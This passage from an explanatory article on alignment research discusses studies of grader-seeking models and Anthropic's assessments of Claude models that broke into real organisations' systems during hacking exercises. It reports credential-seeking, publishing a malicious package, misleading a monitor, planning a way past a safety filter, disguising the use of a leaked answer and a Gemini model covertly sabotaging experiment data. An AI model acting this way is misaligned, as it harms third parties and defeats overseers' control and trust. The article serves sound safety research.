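| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint mostly followed the grader. It had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before the extra training, so the change in its behaviour came from the belief in a grader that rewards honesty.

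In the coding tests, the gaps involving the grader changed much more over training than the gaps between users, leadership and a fictional European law. This suggests that later checkpoints weren't just better at remembering the documents, since a general improvement in memory should have widened all the gaps.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose aims they had chosen. They trained one copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model did too. They also tested a copy that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap was 86 percentage points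 in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the original.

The method's extra training may change more than the intended belief, and models sometimes fail to recall the documents during a complicated task. A gap of zero could therefore mean either that the grader doesn't influence the model's behavior or that the model didn't recall the new belief.

A large gap also doesn't settle whether the model pursues high scores for their own sake or to avoid being retrained. Researchers could test this by using the same kind of documents to teach one copy of the model that scores still change a model's weights and another copy that they no longer do. If the model pleases its grader only to avoid retraining, the second copy should follow the grader less.

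## Language-model agents that sought access

The models that resisted shutdown did so in scenarios researchers had invented. In 2026, during hacking exercises that should have had no internet connection, several of Anthropic's Claude models acted against real organisations, which earned them no points. Anthropic's assessment of four such incidents, published in September, tested the models' motives in several ways.

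Each exercise was a capture-the-flag task, in which the model had to retrieve hidden data (the flag) from a fictional company's machine. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope.

Claude Mythos 5 spent most of a nearly 1,900-action run trying to get accounts, a phone number and the money to pay for one. It eventually published a malicious software package and used leaked credentials to enter a real security company's database. An internal research model of similar ability broke into a stranger's system after its own target had shut down. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional company's. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has assessed only briefly.

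Only the flag earned a score in these runs, so the obvious explanation is that the models sought accounts and credentials in order to reach it.

### A claim that Anthropic withdrew

In its first report, in July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It based this on their chains of thought, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim and accepted that it should not have drawn such a strong conclusion about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements about them.

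The same text also misled an automated monitor, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it read the model's reasoning and about 50% when the researchers gave it only the actions and their results.

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, the researchers showed separate copies of it the result of each action in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only three results, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest.

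This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies were answering a direct question and hadn't read the false statement that there was no internet access. A model that trusts its prompt has some reason to take a realistic website for a good imitation. That reason should have weakened as evidence accumulated, but Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers to a follow-up question acknowledged this. By action 250, only about 15% did. The share dropped to almost zero after the software first condensed the transcript, then rose to about 40% after the second condensation, so the wording of a summary may matter a good deal.

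The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. When it acknowledged possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it retracted the acknowledgment in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. Some of these answers can't have been honest reports of a settled belief, but Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

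### Changing the evidence

The researchers then used resampling to test what affected the model's actions. They edited the transcript at two early points, reran Mythos 5 for five turns, and counted how often it acted outside the intended environment.

When the model was about to publish the package, stronger signs of a real internet raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took the unsanctioned action stayed at about 45%. Earlier, when the model was still exploring, it took the unsanctioned action in 74% to 89% of runs in every condition, and the evidence had no clear effect. In one continuation, the model noted that the site looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

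An unambiguous statement did change the model's behaviour. When a line in the preceding output said that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never published the package by its original route, the real repository. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead, as one would expect if publishing was a means to the flag.

The weaker edits provide less evidence about means and ends than they seem to. Evidence that the internet is real doesn't make the flag harder to reach. In five places, the model's reasoning had included the observation that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated, though none of those steps was itself harmful. An agent whose only goal was the flag, and which gave no weight to harming strangers, would carry on in the same way. The result is therefore evidence of recklessness, Anthropic's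 term for continuing a task even when this could do harm.

To test whether Mythos 5 sought accounts to get the flag, researchers would have to create a case where accounts could not help it do so. For example, they could edit a message to tell the model that the target would never install the package, or that the exercise had already accepted a correct flag. If the model still looked for accounts, the flag would not be its only reason. Anthropic reports no such test for Mythos 5.

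### The momentum effect

In another experiment, the researchers inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 never stopped without this reminder. It stopped 90% of the time when the transcript ended with the reminder, 55% when one of its own turns came after it, 45% when two did and 40% when three did. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

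This behaviour is difficult to explain if the model decides each step afresh from what the step will achieve and what the rules allow. Three turns later, the reminder is still in the transcript, the rule still applies, and the accounts are no more useful than before. Yet the model is much more likely to go on, so something about the intervening turns must affect the choice. In that respect the behaviour resembles a habit, except that it develops within a single session and not through long training.

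Mythos 5 settled on the plan between actions 60 and 69, after reading a document that suggested the plan would lead to the flag. It could then have carried out the later steps without reconsidering why it was taking them. If so, pursuit of the flag explains why the model adopted the plan, and momentum helps explain why it continued after it had a reason to stop.

The effect of the intervening turns has at least two possible explanations. The model may give more weight to whatever it read last, or it may treat its own first step past the reminder as a precedent and infer that the reminder doesn't rule out what it is doing. The second explanation fits the figures slightly better, because most of the fall comes with the first turn (35 points, then 10, then 5). A better test would put three harmless, unrelated turns between the reminder and the action. If the model still stopped only 40% of the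 time, distance alone would explain the result.

A transcript full of earlier steps doesn't lead every model to continue. The researchers gave other Claude models Mythos 5's transcript up to the point just before it committed to the plan. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 held back on the next turn in every sample, while Mythos 5 held back in about 23%. However, the other models were continuing work that wasn't their own, which might have made it easier to abandon.

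### The internal research model

The internal research model used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. When the researchers replayed this period, the model reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. Much later in the original run, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking that company.

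The model's behavior seems to depend on whether its targets are real, but it stopped partly by luck. In reruns from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they are closely linked, the model might never have stopped.

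Evidence that the company was real did matter, because the model never backed off when the researchers made the company look fictitious. The researchers also wrote the start of the model's next piece of reasoning for it. The model backed off every time when they wrote that the target was real, never when they wrote that the internet was simulated, and 14% of the time when they wrote a neutral sentence. So this model's stated conclusion about reality controlled what it did, and the bias was in how it reached that conclusion.

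In the most useful experiment for identifying the model's motive, the researchers changed the instructions to let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When tested just after its target went down, the model ended the task within four turns in every run, but when tested after it had deliberated about the internet, it did so within ten turns in 40% of runs. A model that sought access for its own sake would have had little reason to end the task. The result fits a model that sought other systems because it had no permitted way to fail. The lower rate in the later test again suggests momentum.

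The early version of Opus 4.6 provides similar evidence. After accidentally making its target unreachable, it tried to abort the task but failed because of another configuration error. It tried to abort seven more times during the run and attacked an outside system between attempts.

### Opus 4.7 and permission

When asked during the attack, Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. Its reasons were that the system was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. The researchers therefore predicted that more evidence that the company was real would make no difference, and tested this by comparing such evidence with cues about permission.

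| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Altered data, scanned or tried to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A record showing a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

The business record, which acts as a control for adding text, had no clear effect. The notice cut the total from 69% to 23%. Anthropic concludes that Opus 4.7's actions depended more on whether it thought they were authorised than on whether it thought the target was real.

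This result is cleaner than the Mythos 5 result because two similar edits had different effects, as the researchers expected. But a notice forbidding access also gives the model a new instruction to obey. A neutral correction, such as a list of the exercise's partners that leaves out the company, would avoid this.

The model could also have found the problem and rejected the action by itself, but it seldom considered whether it was authorised. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, it answered every time that it had none for a real company's system. In reruns of the key moments, that question came up in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

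### A second investigation

In a separate incident involving the UK's AI Security Institute in July, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code past the maintainer of a public software project.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited the summary of earlier work that the model received. They added as many as 16 pieces of information saying or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulated copy of the setting or asked it about the situation.

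After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers let it continue, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people.

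The gap between answers and actions is much the same as in Anthropic's experiments, but Anthropic found that a single plain statement ended use of the original route. This may be because Anthropic put its statement directly before the action, while Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a long summary that also contained the attack plan. The momentum effect would predict this difference in results, although the attacks and the wording differed too.

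Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although people who use such assistants also keep these files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the errors had been random, some should have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

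Anthropic has also commissioned METR, which evaluates AI models, to investigate its four incidents independently. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and covers interviews with staff and transcripts from outside the incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is a light review of a different document, based only on that document. For now, the closest thing to an outside check is the work of Järviniemi and colleagues, who studied another incident and discussed their findings with Anthropic as they went.

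### Translating activations into English

Because Mythos 5's statements were unreliable, Anthropic also examined the model's activations to learn how it viewed the situation. Anthropic mainly used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a short English text.

An NLA consists of two models, both adapted from copies of the model under study, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. The first, the verbaliser, takes an activation *h* and writes an explanation *z*. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and tries to recover the activation. Training makes the error

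‖h − AR(z)‖²

as small as possible, where AR(z) is the reconstruction. A good explanation therefore has to carry enough information to rebuild the activation. Unlike a probe, an NLA needs no list of the properties to look for.

The second tool, the template lens, compares an activation with the average activation just before a given word in a large body of text. A high score for "perhaps" means the activation resembles the usual one just before that word. The tool can score only single words.

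Both tools gave slight signs of doubt that the model hadn't expressed. Where Mythos 5's reasoning called the environment simulated, the template lens gave raised scores to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The NLA described something as real in 44 of the 234 actions where the reasoning explicitly mentioned a simulation, even though the surrounding text contained no such language to copy.

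The word "real" is ambiguous here, though. One NLA explanation described a "real" payment page loading, and another described a digital wallet as real and funded. These could mean that the page worked and the wallet held money, which might also be true in a good simulation. The activations may also reflect that a page looks authentic without the model concluding that it is. To check, one could apply the NLA to a run in an equally detailed simulation. If about a fifth of those explanations also contained the word "real", the finding would be weak evidence about hidden doubts.

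The researchers also looked for signs of rationalisation in answers where Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless. They found a stable signal in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%), with explanations such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the NLA may only have described the text.

For the internal research model, the signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it would not attack a real target but then continued. The researchers found no reliable signal in the comparison group, where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But the model stopped after only 15 of its refusals on that question. At a rate of 10 in 210, a group of that size would show no signal about half the time by chance, so a useful comparison would need many more answers.

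NLAs can also invent details. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a more basic objection. Suppose an NLA's output describes an activation as the model's belief that it is being tested, and the description changes as expected when researchers make the prompt look more or less like a test. The description could change in the same way if the activation encoded only that the prompt looks artificial, so the usual checks can't confirm that the model holds the belief.

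Another common objection is that the verbaliser may guess the nearby text and rewrite it, without learning anything else from the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) partly answers this by describing three versions of one model, each trained to conceal something different, that read the same text. The verbaliser gave a different answer for each version, so it must have used differences in the activations. This shows that an NLA can detect something hidden, but a concealed word is much easier to verify than a doubt.

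Anthropic treats both tools' results as weakly suggestive. It trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That ranking is odd, given that the investigation had to withdraw a claim for relying on a chain of thought. The resampling results seem more useful for questions of motive, since they at least measure what the model does.

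### What amplifying a "risky" feature does

An earlier analysis also changed the activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, examines early versions of the model that took overly aggressive actions. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the necessary credentials. When it reported this, the user replied that the model had done it before. The model then searched for credentials in places where it should not have looked. Finding them would not by itself have fixed the bug or submitted the change, so the search was a means to completing the task.

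The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a few active features from a large learned set. They labeled each feature from the texts that activate it most. During the search, features for security risks and "unsafe and risky code" were active, along with features for persisting after failure, trying a fallback and finding a reward. Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to finish the user's task outweighed its assessment of the risk.

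The evidence for that is a set of features that were active at the same time. Neither the features nor the written explanations of the activations clearly showed that the model thought its search was wrong. In another session, a safety filter blocked the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, and the model planned a way around the filter. Features for evasion and policy violation were active, but the explanations described the workaround as legitimate. A feature for rule-breaking can therefore indicate the kind of act without showing that the model disapproves of it, let alone that the model does it because it breaks a rule.

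When the researchers steered the model by suppressing the "unsafe and risky code" feature, it stopped searching for credentials and did the task by ordinary means. Surprisingly, strongly amplifying the feature also stopped the search, but the model then often called the task unsafe and refused.

Anthropic calls this a dual role. The feature seems to represent both the idea of the risky action and a negative judgement of it, so a small amount prompts the idea and a large amount triggers refusal. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common and stronger amplification suppressed it. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative, which supports this reading, but the similarities were at most 0.13 on a scale where 1 is identical.

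A researcher using steering to find a motive would conclude that the feature promotes the search if they only suppressed it, and that it prevents the search if they only amplified it. Researchers therefore need to try several strengths in both directions and examine how the action stops as well as whether it does. Even these tests would not show what the credentials were for, because the feature concerns risk. To test the means-to-end explanation, researchers would have to change the model's representation of whether credentials would let it submit the work.

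Other steering experiments examined destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering toward positive emotions like "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering toward frustration, paranoia or a careful, analytical character had the opposite effect. So whether the model does harm may depend partly on whether it deliberates before acting, which would help explain why a reminder works best immediately before an action. The model could be pursuing the task in both cases.

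### Where the behaviour may have come from

Training may have encouraged these actions even if no trained model values access for its own sake. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with the version that had learned only to predict text, and found that overeager actions and cheating on tasks had increased the most, while concealment and destructive actions had decreased slightly. The researchers traced some of the changes to training examples that rewarded very similar behaviour.

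The search for a cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning was less successful. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by reasoning, correctly, that the setting was simulated. These excuses became rarer in those tasks as training went on, which is evidence against reward steadily strengthening them.

Anthropic also raises the simpler possibility that a model trained in simulations may expect to be in one whenever it is unsure. This expectation could produce many of the same mistakes as reasoning biased towards a goal. One could test between the two explanations by showing the model the same websites during a task that requires no harmful step. A model that learned to expect simulations should still call the websites simulated, whereas a model that had called them simulated to excuse a harmful step would no longer have a reason to.

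One training experiment suggests that the task plays a role. The researchers took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with more exercises that teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks where only accepting failure earned a reward. On a scale from 1 to 10, its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. If learning to accept failure reduced the biased reasoning, that reasoning probably had something to do with avoiding failure. But the extra exercises may also have taught general caution, so the result is only suggestive.

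### Could the tests have found another goal?

Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. Much of their behavior is consistent with this finding. They worked alone, did not hide their actions, and in two cases tried to leave the task or accepted researchers' offer to let them leave. Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it was trying to get for an account.

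But the tests mostly varied whether the target was real and whether the attack was allowed. A model that only wanted the flag and one that also liked to accumulate access would have given much the same results. The two would behave differently only when more access no longer helped with the flag, and the incidents offered little chance to observe that. None of the runs that Anthropic describes in detail is reported to have ended with a captured flag. Mythos 5 ran out of time, Opus 4.7 lost its connection and the early Opus 4.6 used up its budget. Some steps also had no obvious use for the task. Opus 4.7 was looking for a user's name, and it is unclear how deleting a user's account would have helped.

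Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for other incidents, but this doesn't fill the gap because Anthropic was looking for signs of internet access, not unexplained goals.

Reading transcripts can reveal a further goal when the model writes it down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated research project in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment. The model reasoned that it should "intervene subtly" because open resistance would fail, and it secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros. It covertly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs. Cases like this were found partly because the transcripts were so explicit, so they don't show how often a reader would miss a goal that a model left unstated.

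The same caution applies to tools that examine a model's internals. In one session described in the system card, an early version of Mythos Preview accidentally saw an answer it wasn't supposed to use, submitted it and disguised how it knew. Features associated with avoiding suspicion were active at the time. But the model had already written in its reasoning that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so the features confirmed a motive that was visible in the text.

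To find out what the methods can detect, researchers could train a copy of a model to collect credentials for their own sake, without mentioning this in its reasoning, and give it to investigators who don't know what it was trained to do. They could also test the original models in a sealed exercise where the flag is easy to find early and some useless credentials remain accessible. A model that seeks access only to get the flag should submit it and leave the credentials alone. If it keeps collecting them, the investigators would still have to determine whether it has a further goal or is just continuing its earlier search. They could, for example, start a new session that contains the flag and the credentials but no record of the search.
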